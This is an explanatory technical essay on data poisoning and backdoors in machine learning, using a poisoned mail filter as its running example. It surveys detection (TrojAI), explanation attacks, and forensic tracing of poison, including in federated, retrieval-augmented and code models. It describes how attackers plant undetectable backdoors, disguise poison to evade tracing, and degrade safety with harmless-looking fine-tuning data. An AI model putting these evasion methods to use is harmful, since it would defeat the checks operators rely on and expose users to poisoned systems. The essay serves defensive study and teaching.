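In RoFL, each participant sends the masked update with a commitment, a cryptographic value that fixes the update without revealing it. The participant also sends a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the server that a statement about the hidden update is true without revealing anything else about it. For example, the proof can show that no parameter changes by more than 0.01, or that the whole update has a norm of at most 1. The server rejects any update without a valid proof.

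EIFFeL splits each update into pieces and gives them to the other participants, so that no small group can reassemble it. The participants and the server jointly check the pieces and leave out updates that fail. The operator can choose the test, such as comparing an update's direction with that of a trusted one, as long as everyone knows what the test is. The method works only if most participants are honest.

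These proofs stop a phone from inflating its update to outweigh everybody else's, but they do not rule out poisoned training data. A phone whose owner has labelled the clinic's letters as spam can compute its update correctly, stay within the limit and prove it. If ten of 1,000 phones do this in every round, their small effects on the model add up.

The limit is hard to choose because a tight one cuts down honest updates from people with unusual mail, while a loose one can let poisoned updates through. The proofs also take time and data because they must cover every parameter, and a modern language model has billions. Allouah, Guerraoui and Stephan warn that stronger integrity checks can make training orders of magnitude more expensive. A mail operator might reasonably use proofs for a small filter or a small adjustable part of a large model, but probably not for an entire large model.

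### When privacy and robustness conflict

Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning*, calculated the lowest error possible when participants want privacy from the server as well as protection from one another. They assumed n participants with m records each. Up to f of them, fewer than half, are hostile and may send anything. The server follows the rules but is curious, so everything an honest participant sends must be differentially private. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the error is then at least

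> d / (ε²nm²) + (f/n) × 1 / (ε²m²) + (f/n) × G²

where d is the number of parameters and G measures how much honest participants' data differ. The first term is the cost of privacy alone, and the third is the cost of robustness alone. The middle term is the extra cost of having both.

Halving ε quadruples the first two terms. If each participant holds one record and the error must stay the same, the tolerable share of hostile participants falls with the square of ε. For example, halving ε would reduce a tolerable share of 4% to 1%.

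The extra error (the middle term) is often small compared with the error due to privacy (the first term). The first term is d/f times the middle one, so with 1,000,000 parameters and 100 hostile participants it is 10,000 times larger. But this holds only if the server combines the updates in the best possible way. If the server uses the median, the known guarantee multiplies the middle term by d, which makes the middle term 100 times larger than the first in the same example.

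Allouah and colleagues found a rule that achieves the best possible error, up to logarithmic factors, for a class of fairly simple models. With n participants, f of them hostile, the rule averages the group of n − f updates that vary least from one another. Finding that group among 1,000 participants, ten of them hostile, requires checking about 2.6 × 10²³ groups. The researchers' experiment used seven participants and a model with 69 parameters. A later rule avoids checking every group, but its running time grows with the cube of the number of parameters.

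Allouah and colleagues proved the lower bound for estimating an average, which is a basic step in training but not the same as training a neural network. The full formula also requires very strict privacy, with ε below about 0.003 for 1,000 participants with 100 records each. The middle term alone requires only ε below 1, so the conflict does not depend on the stricter assumption.

Other theorems seem to contradict this. Allouah and colleagues cite 2022 work by Georgiev and Hopkins, and by Hopkins and colleagues, showing that privacy and robustness help each other. Those results assume that participants trust the server with their data and that only the finished model has to be private.

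A private method that almost never fails on clean data is automatically robust to some poison, because k poisoned records can multiply its risk of failure by at most e^(kε). If the original risk is one in a billion and ε = 0.1, 100 poisoned records can raise it to at most about 0.002%. The same bound is useless for a method with an original risk of 1%, because it exceeds 100%.

A robust estimate, such as a median, can also be made private. One method counts, for each possible answer, how many records somebody would have to change to produce it, then chooses an answer at random, strongly favouring those with low counts. Changing one record alters each count by at most one, so it changes each answer's probability by only a limited factor, as differential privacy requires. Because the original estimate is robust, the answers with low counts all lie close together, so the random choice adds little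 error.

Both sets of theorems are true because they assume the noise is added in different places. Suppose 1,000 participants each hold a number between 0 and 1, and privacy requires noise with a standard deviation of 10. A trusted server adds the noise once, to the total, which shifts the average by about 0.01. The server can also see the individual numbers and reject anything above 1, so 20 hostile participants can move the average by at most 0.02.

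If the server might be used to learn individual participants' data, each participant has to add that much noise separately, and the average is then off by about 0.32. This noise also hides hostile contributions. A hostile participant can send a value of 20, which looks like ordinary noise, and 20 such participants can move the average by 0.4.

Secure aggregation is a compromise between the two. Each participant adds noise with a standard deviation of only 0.32, and the protocol hides the individual messages. The noise in the total has a standard deviation of about 10, so the average is off by about 0.01, as it was with a trusted server. The lower bound does not apply because it assumes that participants do not communicate, and here they share secret numbers.

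The server still needs proofs that each participant's value is within a permitted range, or one participant could send a value of a million. A range of −1.5 to 2.5 would almost never exclude an honest participant, and 20 hostile participants could then move the average by only about 0.05. The hostile participants could also leave out their own noise, but that would reduce the noise in the total by only 1%.

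## Using explanations to inspect a suspect model

Some poison may get past all these defences, and an operator who downloads a finished model never sees most of its training data. Behavioural tests can show that a model makes certain mistakes. To find out why, an inspector can ask which parts of an input led to a decision, which training examples influenced that decision, and whether the model contains a rule that acts like a trigger.

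### Which words drove a decision

Feature attribution scores each part of an input by how much it contributed to the output. The simplest method uses the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when one feature changes slightly. The gradient can understate a feature's contribution. Suppose a clinic's name adds 1 to a message's spam score the first time it appears and nothing after that. In a letter that mentions the clinic three times, a slight change in the count has no effect, so the gradient is zero, even though removing the name altogether would lower the score by 1.

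Integrated gradients, a more careful method, averages the gradient along a path from a neutral baseline, such as an empty message, to the real one:

> attribution of feature i = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × average of ∂f/∂xᵢ between b and x

Here x is the message, b is the baseline, f is the spam score and ∂f/∂xᵢ is the gradient for feature i. As the count rises from zero mentions to three, the gradient is 1 for the first third of the path and 0 for the rest, so it averages 1/3. Multiplying this average by the three mentions gives 1, the correct contribution. A different baseline can give a different answer.

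An attribution covers one message at a time. It might highlight a trigger phrase in a fraudulent message, but only if somebody already had that message and thought to inspect it. For the clinic's letters, it would highlight the clinic's name without showing which reports led the filter to treat the name as suspicious.

### Which reports influenced it

Influence functions estimate how a decision would change if one training example had been missing, without retraining the model. Koh and Liang proposed using them as explanations in 2017. The estimate is

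> L(x) without z − L(x) with z ≈ (1/n) × ∇L(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

where x is the inspected message with its correct label, z is one of the n training reports and L is the loss. Each ∇L lists how the loss on that message changes as each parameter changes. H, the Hessian, is a table of how sharply the average training loss curves around the trained parameters. In words, the formula estimates how far the parameters would move without z, then how much that movement would change the loss on x. A negative result means that the model would do better on x without z.

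In the one-parameter model used earlier, suppose 99 training values are 0 and an attacker adds a 10, so training sets w to 0.1. For a test value of −1, the formula predicts that removing the 10 would lower the loss by 0.218, and retraining without it actually lowers the loss by 0.21. Removing one of the zeros would raise the loss by only 0.002, so the poisoned value has about 100 times as much effect.

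The method is much less exact for neural networks. For a model with a million parameters, H has a trillion entries, so inspectors have to approximate it. Training may not have reached the kind of minimum the formula assumes. The formula also treats examples one at a time, and if 10,000 false reports agree, removing any one of them changes hardly anything.

### Whether the model contains a trigger

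Trigger reconstruction needs no suspicious message. For each category t, the inspector searches for one small change δ that moves many different inputs into that category:

> Choose δ to minimise (average of L(x + δ, t) over sample inputs x) + λ × (size of δ)

The number λ sets how strongly the search favours small changes. In a clean model, the change usually has to be large enough to make the inputs resemble category t. In a backdoored model, a change close to the trigger is enough, so one category needs a much smaller change than the others.

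With a 40-category classifier, the inspector can compare 40 sizes. The mail filter has only two, so its operator would have to compare it with filters known to be clean. If a fraudulent message needs about 15 extra words to pass as legitimate in the clean filters but only three in the suspect one, staff have reason to worry and can test those three words.

Weight analysis is a faster alternative, which looks for statistical oddities in the parameters without running the model on any input.

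### The TrojAI tests

The largest trial of these methods was TrojAI, a programme run by IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research funder. It began in 2020, and *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) gives its final results. The organisers built 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors. The models ranged from malware detectors with a few layers to language models with up to 9 billion parameters.

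In each round, research teams received a set of models for developing their detectors. NIST then ran the detectors on hidden models, using machines without internet access so that nobody could solve the problem by hand. The organisers also held back a third set of models to check whether teams had tuned their detectors to the test.

The main measure was the AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen poisoned model a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one, which is 0.5 for guessing. The table shows some results for trigger reconstruction, with a range where more than one team has a result.

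| What the inspected models did | Date | Hidden test models | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified images | February 2021 | 288 | 0.61–0.93 |
| Judged the sentiment of text | April 2021 | 480 | 0.79–0.94 |
| Found objects in images | February 2023 | 185 | 0.93 |
| Detected Android malware | November 2023 | 120 | 0.99 |
| Detected botnet traffic | February 2024 | 48 | 0.71 |
| Generated text | April 2024 | 12 | 1.00 |

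These figures probably overstate the method's performance, because they come from the 17 rounds in which Reese and colleagues consider it to have worked acceptably. The perfect score is also based on only 12 models. If six of those were clean and none caused a false alarm, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 39%, with 95% confidence.

In a round on detectors of malicious PDF files, one team trained a classifier to recognise poisoned models from their feature attributions, with an AUC of up to 0.99. Weight analysis worked best on small models when the team had similar models for comparison, and much less well on large models.

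Attempts to read the backdoor's rule directly had mixed results. One group used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into many simpler features. Some features clearly corresponded to ideas such as quantity or music, but the group could not show that any corresponded to the trigger. Linear probes, which use a single direction in the network's internal activity to separate two kinds of input, did better. Across triggers planted in 40 language models, the best probe for each trigger had an average AUC of 0.935. However, the researchers trained the probes on labelled examples containing the trigger, which an inspector wouldn't normally have.

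### False alarms

Reese and colleagues describe false alarms as a major problem throughout the programme. In nine of the first 12 rounds, at least half of the teams wrongly flagged the same 4% to 14% of clean models. In the other three rounds the figure was 1% to 3%.

In some rounds, the clean models that looked poisoned had gone through more adversarial training, which teaches a model to resist small, deliberate changes to its inputs. A defence against one kind of attack may therefore make a clean model look poisoned, although the pattern did not hold in every round. In one round, half of these clean models had trained on the same one of 11 data sources.

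Clean models can also learn shortcuts that behave like triggers, such as associating cows with grass. The organisers searched for small patches that would make image classifiers fail and found some that worked on clean models, though less reliably than planted triggers. Finding such a patch reveals a real weakness in the model but is not evidence that anyone put it there.

### Why competition results may not carry over

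About half of the TrojAI models were poisoned, surely a far higher share than among the models people download. Suppose a detector flags 90% of poisoned models and 8% of clean ones. If half of 200 models are poisoned, it flags 90 poisoned models and 8 clean ones, so 92% of its flags are correct. If only 100 of 100,000 models are poisoned, it flags 90 poisoned models and 7,992 clean ones, so only about 1% of its flags are correct.

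Competitors also know roughly what they are looking for. The organisers tested detectors from three image rounds on models from the other rounds and found that some had learned the peculiarities of a single round, although one team's later detectors generalised better. They also tried weaker backdoors, whose triggers worked less often. An attacker who can send thousands of messages may accept a trigger that works half the time. On question-answering models with weaker backdoors, the typical detector's AUC fell by less than 0.05. On language models, four detectors that had scored a perfect 1.00 became much less consistent, and the worst result was close to chance.

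Later evaluations found similar problems. *SoK: The Last Line of Defense* (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that only about a fifth used ImageNet-1K, a harder image dataset than the usual ones. It warns that good results on easy datasets create a false sense of security. In *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025), the best detector was 96% accurate on an attack with a one-pixel trigger but 68% accurate on a variant of it. Backdoors that redirected images from one category were also harder to detect than those that redirected images from all categories.

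Setting the alarm threshold is difficult when the inspector has only one unfamiliar model. *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (2026) used 4,850 backdoored and 426 clean models in its main benchmark, and re-tuned the competing detectors' thresholds for every combination of dataset and network design. That makes the comparison fair, but an inspector may have no such collection of models for tuning.

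The detector in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) flagged every backdoored language model in its tests. In its original form, it also flagged two clean models that were unusual only in being trained with a quarter of the usual step size. The paper recommends an adjusted score, but for one family of models the threshold still depends on a single clean model.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), mentioned earlier, sets a theoretical limit on inspection. It proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest trainer can plant backdoors that no efficient test of a model's outputs can find, and that for certain models built on random features, even full access to the parameters and training data does not help. An attacker who can only poison labels is in a weaker position, because *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*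 proves that a defender with enough labelled examples could learn the trigger rule by repeating the attacker's training.

### How poisoning damages explanations

A correct explanation of a poisoned model can mislead staff, as in the attack on the clinic, but an explanation can also be false. Noppel and Wressnegger (2024), in *SoK: Explainable Machine Learning in Adversarial Environments*, document that an attacker can train a model so that its explanations look normal when its decisions are not. They considered it an open question how far an attacker could do this by poisoning data alone, so the risk seems greater from a contractor or a model's publisher than from users who file false reports.

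Staff can check an explanation by removing the highlighted words and running the message through the filter again. If the decision stays the same, the explanation has probably missed something, though the message may have had several features that were each enough to produce that decision. This check is worth doing before anyone uses an explanation as evidence in a dispute.

### What explanations reveal to outsiders

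Explanations can reveal whether a model was trained on a particular record. In *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019) tested whether an attacker could infer this from feature attributions. Training tends to push the boundary between categories away from the training examples. Near the boundary, small changes to an input affect the model's output more, so the attribution scores vary more from feature to feature. Low variation therefore suggests that the record was in the training data.

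The attack worked on shopping records and Texas hospital records, where the models were much more accurate on training data than on new data (98% versus 52% for the hospital records). It did no better than guessing on census records and on a dataset of diabetic patients, where the two accuracies were nearly equal. It also failed on images, because attributions varied too much from one image to another. *SoK: Privacy Attacks on Machine Learning via Explainable AI* (2026) also reports that leakage depends on the number of features and categories and on how closely the model has fitted its training data, so one test cannot give a rate for all models.

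When the attacker already knew the model's loss on a record, the attribution added nothing. The danger is greatest when an operator hides the filter's confidence to protect privacy but publishes attributions, which may reveal the same information. SmoothGrad, which averages attributions over many randomly altered copies of an input, resisted the attack. Shokri and colleagues put this down to its use of unnatural inputs, which can also make the explanation less faithful to the model.

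Explanations based on influence functions are much worse for privacy, because they show people training examples. On data with many features, Shokri and colleagues could reconstruct almost the entire training set by requesting enough explanations. Unusual records appeared especially often, which put members of minorities at high risk. If the mail filter explained a blocked letter by showing the five most influential reports, it would show one user other people's mail.

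Attackers can also use explanations to improve their attacks. *SoK: Explainable Machine Learning for Computer Security Applications* (2022) describes their use in copying, evading and poisoning models. TrojAI's organisers used feature attribution to design the triggers in some of their malware rounds. Even a simple explanation gives useful feedback, because once the filter starts listing the clinic's name as a reason for blocking mail, the attacker knows that the false reports have worked.

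### Who should see the explanations

The most informative explanations are also the riskiest to publish, so it makes sense to give different people different access. Someone whose message went to spam needs a short reason and a way to appeal, but not other people's reports. An auditor bound by confidentiality could examine the parameters, the most influential reports and the training records. The operator should limit how many explanations one account can request, because an attacker would need many of them to reconstruct the training set.

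Auditors can also use access that the public would not be given. In *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (2026), an authority checks models for backdoors whose trigger is an ordinary feature of the input rather than an added pattern. The authority prescribes how the provider must train its models, so it can train its own clean and poisoned models in the same way and compare the provider's model with them. The larger of two tests used 90 of each. This approach reduces the risk of mistaking an unusual training method for a backdoor, but it requires a lot of computing, and few authorities have the power to dictate how a company trains its spam filter.

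Under restricted access, users have to trust an auditor whom the operator may have chosen and paid, and independent researchers can't look for what the auditor missed. I think restricted access is still the better choice for a mail filter trained on private letters, provided the auditor is independent and publishes the methods used and the error rates. The case for openness is stronger when the training data is already public.

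### Whether simpler models are safer

A model that people can read directly needs no separate explanation method, but it may still be vulnerable to poisoning. In the experiments described earlier, small amounts of poison badly damaged support vector machines and SpamBayes, and random label errors hurt linear classifiers more than a random forest, which is harder to read.

Damage is easier to see in a simple model. The attack on SpamBayes greatly raised the spam scores of rare words, so an operator who ranked words by how much their scores had changed since the previous week would find those rare words near the top. A neural network spreads a similar change over its many parameters. Reese and colleagues likewise found that oversized networks doing simple tasks gave attackers more room to hide a backdoor.

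An operator who needs the accuracy of a neural network could train a simple word-scoring filter on the same reports each week and use it only as an alarm. The filter would probably show the clinic's name becoming a sign of spam before the first patient complained. It would miss a trigger that depends on a combination of words, and any backdoor that was already in the downloaded language model.

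## Tracing a wrong decision and repairing the model

Inspection may show that the mail filter has learned to treat the clinic's name as a sign of spam. The operator then has to find the reports that caused this, get the letters delivered again and repair the filter. Some repairs destroy evidence, so the order of these steps matters.

### The first hours

Suppose the clinic complains on a Thursday and the next weekly retraining is due on Sunday. Before changing anything, staff save a misfiled letter exactly as it arrived, along with the filter's decision and confidence. They copy the filter version in use and the dataset, code, settings and random seed used to train it, and pause the automatic deletion of records about that dataset. They log a hash of every copy. They also cancel Sunday's retraining because it would train the filter on another week of false reports.

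Next they look for an earlier version to restore, a step known as rollback. Classifying one letter takes a fraction of a second, so they can run it through all 20 stored versions. Suppose versions 16 to 20 block the letter and version 15 is the latest that delivers it. The poison may have started to build up before version 15. If versions 11 to 15 put the letter's chance of being spam at 2%, 2%, 9%, 24% and 43%, then version 12, the last before the rise, is the safer choice.

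Version 12 is eight weeks older than the current version and was not trained on the newest spam, so staff test it on the latest hand-labelled messages before deploying it. If its accuracy is below the 98% limit, they could keep the current version and let the clinic's authenticated mail bypass the filter. This helps the clinic but not other victims who haven't complained yet. Rollback also fails if the poisoning happened before the oldest stored version was trained, or if the poison came with the downloaded language model that every version shares.

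### Ruling out innocent data

Once the letters are arriving again, staff can look for the cause. *Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) presents a way to find the poisoned examples that caused a single wrong decision without knowing the type of attack.

Influence functions, which score training examples one at a time, did badly at identifying the poisoned examples because each one contributes so little. On a backdoored CIFAR-10 image classifier, their precision (the share of flagged examples that were poisoned) and recall (the share of poisoned examples that were flagged) were both below 69%. On ImageNet, a much larger image collection, the calculation had not finished after 15 days on four graphics processors.

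Shan and colleagues instead look for groups of innocent examples and rule them out. If innocent examples disappear from the training data, poison makes up more of what is left, so the model should be at least as confident in the attacker's answer as before. If the poison disappears, the model's confidence should collapse. The algorithm works like this:

1. For every example still under suspicion, calculate how the model's last layer would change if the model forgot that example. "Forgetting" means learning to give every category the same probability, which in the mail filter is 50% spam and 50% legitimate.
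2. Split the suspects into two groups, putting examples with similar effects together.
3. Copy the model and train the copy briefly to forget one group while still classifying the rest of the training data correctly.
4. Run the misclassified input through the copy. If the copy is at least as confident in the attacker's label as the original was, clear the whole group.
5. Split the remaining suspects again, and stop when neither new group passes the test. The algorithm blames whatever is left.

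In symbols, the test in step 4 clears a group if

> L(x, y, w) ≥ L(x, y, w⁻)

where x is the misclassified input, y is the attacker's label, w is the original model and w⁻ is the copy that has forgotten the group. In one backdoor test, the original model's average loss on the attacker's label was 0.09, which corresponds to about 91% confidence. Forgetting an innocent group lowered the loss to 0.02, or 98% confidence. Forgetting the poison raised it to 6.91, or 0.1%. With a gap that wide, the test is easy to read.

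Shan and colleagues traced 1,000 wrong decisions for each of nine combinations of attack and dataset. Precision was at least 98.4% and recall at least 96.8% in all nine. The table shows six of them.

| Attack | Training examples | Precision | Recall | Minutes per trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor, small photographs | 50,000 | 99.5% | 98.9% | 11 |
| Backdoor, face recognition | 2,622,000 | 99.8% | 99.9% | 209 |
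| Backdoor triggered by real eyeglasses | 762 | 99.5% | 97.1% | 2 |
| Clean-label targeted, small photographs | 50,000 | 98.4% | 96.8% | 19 |
| Clean-label targeted, ImageNet | 1,281,167 | 99.1% | 97.9% | 194 |
| Clean-label backdoor, malware | 600,000 | 99.2% | 98.2% | 58 |

At the lowest of these rates, tracing would identify 9,680 of the 10,000 false reports about the clinic and wrongly flag about 157 honest ones.

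Detectors designed to run before an attack did much worse when Shan and colleagues used them for tracing. One had 95.3% precision on the first attack in the table and 2.1% on the last. Attackers who knew about the tracing method could try to make their poison resemble innocent data, but this made the attack much less successful before it made the poison hard to trace. In one case, it cut the attack's success rate from 99.5% to 28.3%, while the tracing method's precision and recall stayed above 95%.

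The same procedure can help distinguish poisoning from other causes of error. If the first round clears neither group, Shan and colleagues conclude that poison did not cause the decision. In their tests, this rule produced no false alarms for ordinary errors or for inputs altered to fool an unpoisoned model.

These results are from 2022 and cover only images and malware. The first three attacks in the table also poisoned 10% of the training data, a much larger share than most of the attacks on the mail filter would need.

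### Ways a trace can fail

The algorithm needs the complete training set. If the average report is 50 kilobytes, a week's reports fill 50 gigabytes and a year's fill 2.6 terabytes. Storing that much is cheap, but it means keeping a year of people's private mail. An operator who deletes each week's reports after training cannot run this kind of trace.

Shan and colleagues also warn of false flags. An attacker might craft an input that the filter misclassifies in a way that implicates an innocent supplier's data, then report the error so that the operator blames that supplier. They recommend that a person confirm any result before the operator takes lasting action.

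*UTrace* (Rose, Lycklama and colleagues, 2024) identifies a weakness in the forgetting step. The test works because a backdoored model is usually very confident about inputs that contain the trigger, and forgetting the poison removes that confidence. An attacker can avoid a large drop in confidence by mixing many random labels into the poison, so that the model gives the attacker's category only a slightly higher probability than the others. Suppose a model with ten categories gives the attacker's category 12% and each of the others about 9.8%. The attack still works because 12% is the highest probability. Forgetting the poison lowers it to 10%, which raises the loss by only 0.18, compared with 6.82 in the example above.

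Rose and colleagues tested this trick on a related method, Camel, which makes the model forget one contributor's whole dataset at a time. They scored each trace 1 if the guilty contributor ranked first among ten suspects, 1/2 for second place, 1/3 for third, and so on. Camel averaged 1.00 against an ordinary backdoor, 0.65 against the noisy one, and 0.32 against a noisy backdoor that also gave each category a different wrong label. Random ranking would average 0.29.

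More exact forgetting would not solve the problem when several contributors supply poisoned reports. Suppose a backdoor needs 100 poisoned reports and two accounts supply 100 each. Retraining without either account leaves the other's reports, so the backdoor survives and the removed account looks innocent. Rose and colleagues proved that this can happen even with perfect retraining, if the model is flexible enough to learn the clean and poisoned data together.

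### Tracing participants in shared training

In federated learning the server has no training examples to trace. FLForensics, which Jia, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, describe, works from the participants' updates. During some training rounds, the server saves the shared model and every update it receives. When somebody later reports a wrong decision, the server gives each participant i a score:

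> sᵢ = −(sum over the saved rounds t of αₜ × ∇L(x, y, wₜ) · gₜᵢ)

Here gₜᵢ is the participant's update in round t, wₜ is the shared model at that time and αₜ is the step size. The score adds up how far the participant's updates pushed the model towards the wrong answer.

A high score alone is weak evidence of an attack. An honest user who receives a lot of legitimate mail will also push the model towards "legitimate", the label the attacker wants for fraud. The server therefore calculates a second score using a random input with the same label. The honest user scores high on both inputs, whereas the attacker scores high mainly on the fraudulent one. For example, the honest user might score 7 and 9, the attacker 8 and 1, and an uninvolved user close to zero on both.

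FLForensics groups participants with similar pairs of scores, sets aside the groups whose average first score is not positive, and flags as attackers the remaining groups whose second scores are low relative to their first. As Jia and colleagues define it, this comparison always flags at least one group if any group has a positive average first score, because at least one group's ratio must be at or below the average. Running it on an ordinary mistake could therefore flag honest participants, so the server should first check that poisoning caused the error.

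Jia and colleagues report that the method accurately identified hostile participants on five datasets, including in many cases where defences during training had failed. They also found that Shan and colleagues' algorithm performed less well on unbalanced data, which matters for the mail filter because some kinds of mail are a thousand times rarer than others.

The server has to access and keep individual updates, which secure aggregation prevents. Rose and colleagues built UTrace, which traces contributors without exposing their data. They designed it for a related setting rather than for federated learning itself. Data owners split each record into random-looking pieces and give the pieces to several servers. No server can read the data alone, but the servers can train a model on it together.

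UTrace compares the direction in which each training example pushed the model with the direction that would make the wrong decision more likely. It does this at several saved points in training, then averages the 32 highest similarities for each owner. Averaging all of an owner's examples would hide a small amount of poison. If 50 of an owner's 5,000 images are poisoned and have a similarity of 0.9, and the rest have a similarity of 0.1, the overall average is 0.108 but the average of the top 32 is 0.9. An example's similarity doesn't depend on how many copies of it other owners supplied, so two owners cannot conceal each other's poison, as they can when the test is to make the model forget one owner's data.

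The servers reveal only a score for each owner and nothing about individual records. The table shows the share of guilty owners that UTrace identified among ten owners of CIFAR-10 photographs. The alarm threshold was meant to accuse 0.1% of innocent owners.

| Attack | One guilty owner | Two | Four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary backdoor | 99.8% | 99.4% | 95.5% |
| Subpopulation poisoning | 72.2% | 63.5% | 24.0% |
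| Clean-label backdoor | 35.3% | 26.1% | 0.2% |
| Clean-label targeted poisoning | 50.0% | 18.8% | 0% |

Privacy protection therefore still allows good tracing of crude attacks, but not of subtle ones that several owners share. Forgetting-based tracing did better than UTrace on the clean-label backdoor, finding the guilty owner 79.4% of the time when there was only one. In the last row, where four owners were guilty, no score was high enough for UTrace to flag anyone, but one of the four always ranked first. An investigator could use that ranking to decide whom to question first.

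The preparation for tracing took 374 hours, or 1,372 hours with protection against servers that actively cheat. Either is too long for a filter that retrains every week. Once the preparation was complete, a trace took between 44 seconds and about four minutes on a local network, and up to six hours over a simulated long-distance connection.

### Retrieval and code systems

Recent systems trace errors in models whose parameters the investigator cannot see. *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces RAGForensics, a system for language models that look up documents before answering. It fetches the documents closest to the user's question and asks a language model whether each one led to the wrong answer. It removes those that did and fetches replacements until it has enough harmless documents to answer the question.

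Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) say in *Who Taught the Lie?* that this can fail if the attacker disguises the link between the poisoned text and the answer. Their system, RAGOrigin, also measures how much each document makes the wrong answer more likely. They tested it against 15 attacks and on collections of up to 16.7 million texts, and report high accuracy throughout.

Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Beware What You Autocomplete*, trace insecure suggestions from code-completion models to poisoned training examples. Their system, CodeTracer, uses a language model to describe what is unsafe about a suggestion. It then retrieves similar code from the training data and uses the language model to check whether each piece behaves in the same unsafe way. In the usual test, it had to find 20 poisoned examples among 80,000 clean ones. Gao and colleagues report high accuracy and few false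 alarms.

CodeTracer finds code that resembles the harmful output, which may not be the code that caused it. It could easily implicate an honest programmer who once published the same security mistake. These retrieval and code systems also rely on users to report errors honestly, so they do not handle false reports.

### Cause, source and intent

Tracing the clinic's letters may show that certain reports caused the filter to block them. Establishing that particular accounts supplied those reports, or that particular people meant harm, requires other evidence.

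| Finding | Evidence for it | How it could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| These reports caused the failure | Retraining without them fixes the letters, and retraining without an equal number of random reports does not | The list includes honest reports, or a false flag misled the trace |
| These accounts supplied the reports | Records that the operator made when the reports arrived | A record is missing or altered, or names only an intermediary |
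| These people meant harm | Login histories, payments, messages between the accounts or a confession | Somebody stole the accounts, or the users honestly thought the letters were spam |

The comparison with random reports matters because any retraining changes a few decisions. The operator should repeat both kinds of retraining with several random seeds. If a close decision flips in half of the random trials, its flipping is weak evidence against anybody.

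Training data can damage a model even when nobody wrote it to do harm, as two studies show. In *Follow the Gradient* (October 2026), Reddy, Abbas and colleagues traced the loss of safety in language models to ordinary training examples. They analysed 939,343 examples in about an hour on eight high-end processors. The examples most closely aligned with unsafe behaviour included arithmetic problems told as stories and records of software tools failing. The paper cites an earlier study in which over 70% of attempts to bypass a model's safeguards succeeded after training on 100 harmless-looking examples chosen in a similar way, compared with 13% after training on 100 random examples.

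Jia and colleagues note that a hostile participant may be a genuine one that an attacker has compromised, as with the stolen accounts in the clinic case.

### The arithmetic of false accusations

Suppose 50 of the filter's 100,000 users are hostile, and a tracing tool flags 97% of hostile users and 1% of innocent ones. It would flag about 48 hostile users and about 1,000 innocent ones, so fewer than one in 20 flagged users would be hostile.

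This problem remains despite the high precision in Shan and colleagues' tests. In the first row of their table, 5,000 of the 50,000 images were poisoned, and the algorithm wrongly flagged about 25 of the 45,000 clean ones, or 0.055%. A tool with the same error rates for users would flag 49 of the 50 hostile users and about 55 innocent ones. Precision would fall from 99.5% to 47% because hostile users are rarer than poisoned images were. For 95% of the flagged users to be hostile, the tool could wrongly flag only about one innocent user in 39,000.

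Independent evidence helps a lot. If a second check also flags 97% of guilty users and 1% of innocent ones, and its errors are unrelated to those of the first, both checks will flag about 47 guilty and 10 innocent users. A similar trace on the same letter would not be independent, because it would probably make the same mistakes. Evidence that the accounts signed up within minutes of one another might be, though a school that registers all its staff in one morning would produce the same pattern.

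The operator can also match the response to the strength of the evidence. Quarantining the reports of all 1,050 or so flagged users would remove about 1% of the week's data and could be undone the next day. Closing their accounts would cut about 1,000 innocent people off from their mail. Before closing any account or passing a name to the police, the operator should have a person review the case and give the user a chance to reply.

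### Denying what trained a model

The people involved may deny their recorded actions, which security engineers call repudiation. For example, a supplier may deny having sent the poisoned data, and an operator accused of training on private letters may deny having used them.

Inspecting the finished model may not settle the dispute, because different data can produce the same model. In the one-parameter model used earlier, training pulls w towards the mean of the data. A batch containing 0 and 10 moves w the same way as a batch containing 4 and 6. Both have a mean of 5, so nobody could tell from w which batch the operator had used.

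An honest operator can prove how a neural network was trained by keeping a history that lists the batch of examples used at each step and the parameters before and after it. An auditor then repeats the steps and checks that the parameters match. A dishonest operator could forge the history by replacing a batch that contains a patient's letter with another batch that changes the model in almost the same way. The history would then falsely indicate that the model was never trained on the letter. Researchers have tried this kind of forgery on neural networks.

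*Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) found that the forgeries available at the time were easy to detect. An honest repetition on different hardware never matches perfectly, because computers round numbers and may add them up in a different order. But the mismatch from a forged batch was often several orders of magnitude larger than these rounding errors. An exact forgery would escape this check. Suliman and colleagues show that infinitely many batches may have exactly the right effect, but most of them contain impossible values, such as pixels outside the range from 0 to 255. They suspect, but have not proved, that finding a valid one may be infeasible even for simple models.

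The auditor can make this check only if the operator kept the history, because the final model doesn't record the steps to repeat. Spot checks may also miss a small forgery. An auditor who repeats 300 random steps has a 95% chance of finding at least one forged step if the operator forged 1% of them, but a 3% chance if the operator forged one in 10,000.

If the operator lodges a hash of the dataset and its training order with an outside party before anyone complains, the operator cannot later swap a batch without contradicting that hash. Similarly, a receipt for each batch, signed by the supplier, would stop the supplier from denying having sent it, unless somebody had stolen the supplier's key.

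### Rollback, retraining and unlearning

Rolling back stops the immediate harm, but the operator eventually needs an up-to-date filter without the poison. Instead of retraining fully, the operator can use machine unlearning, which adjusts the existing model to remove the influence of chosen examples.

| Repair | Time for the mail filter | Certainty | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollback | Minutes | Removes all poison that arrived after the chosen version, and none that arrived before | Stored versions and a recent test set |
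| Full retraining | Hours | Removes the influence of every report left out, but keeps any poison that the trace missed | All the remaining training data |
| Unlearning | Usually much less than retraining | Depends on the method and the attack | The poisoned reports, and often some clean ones |

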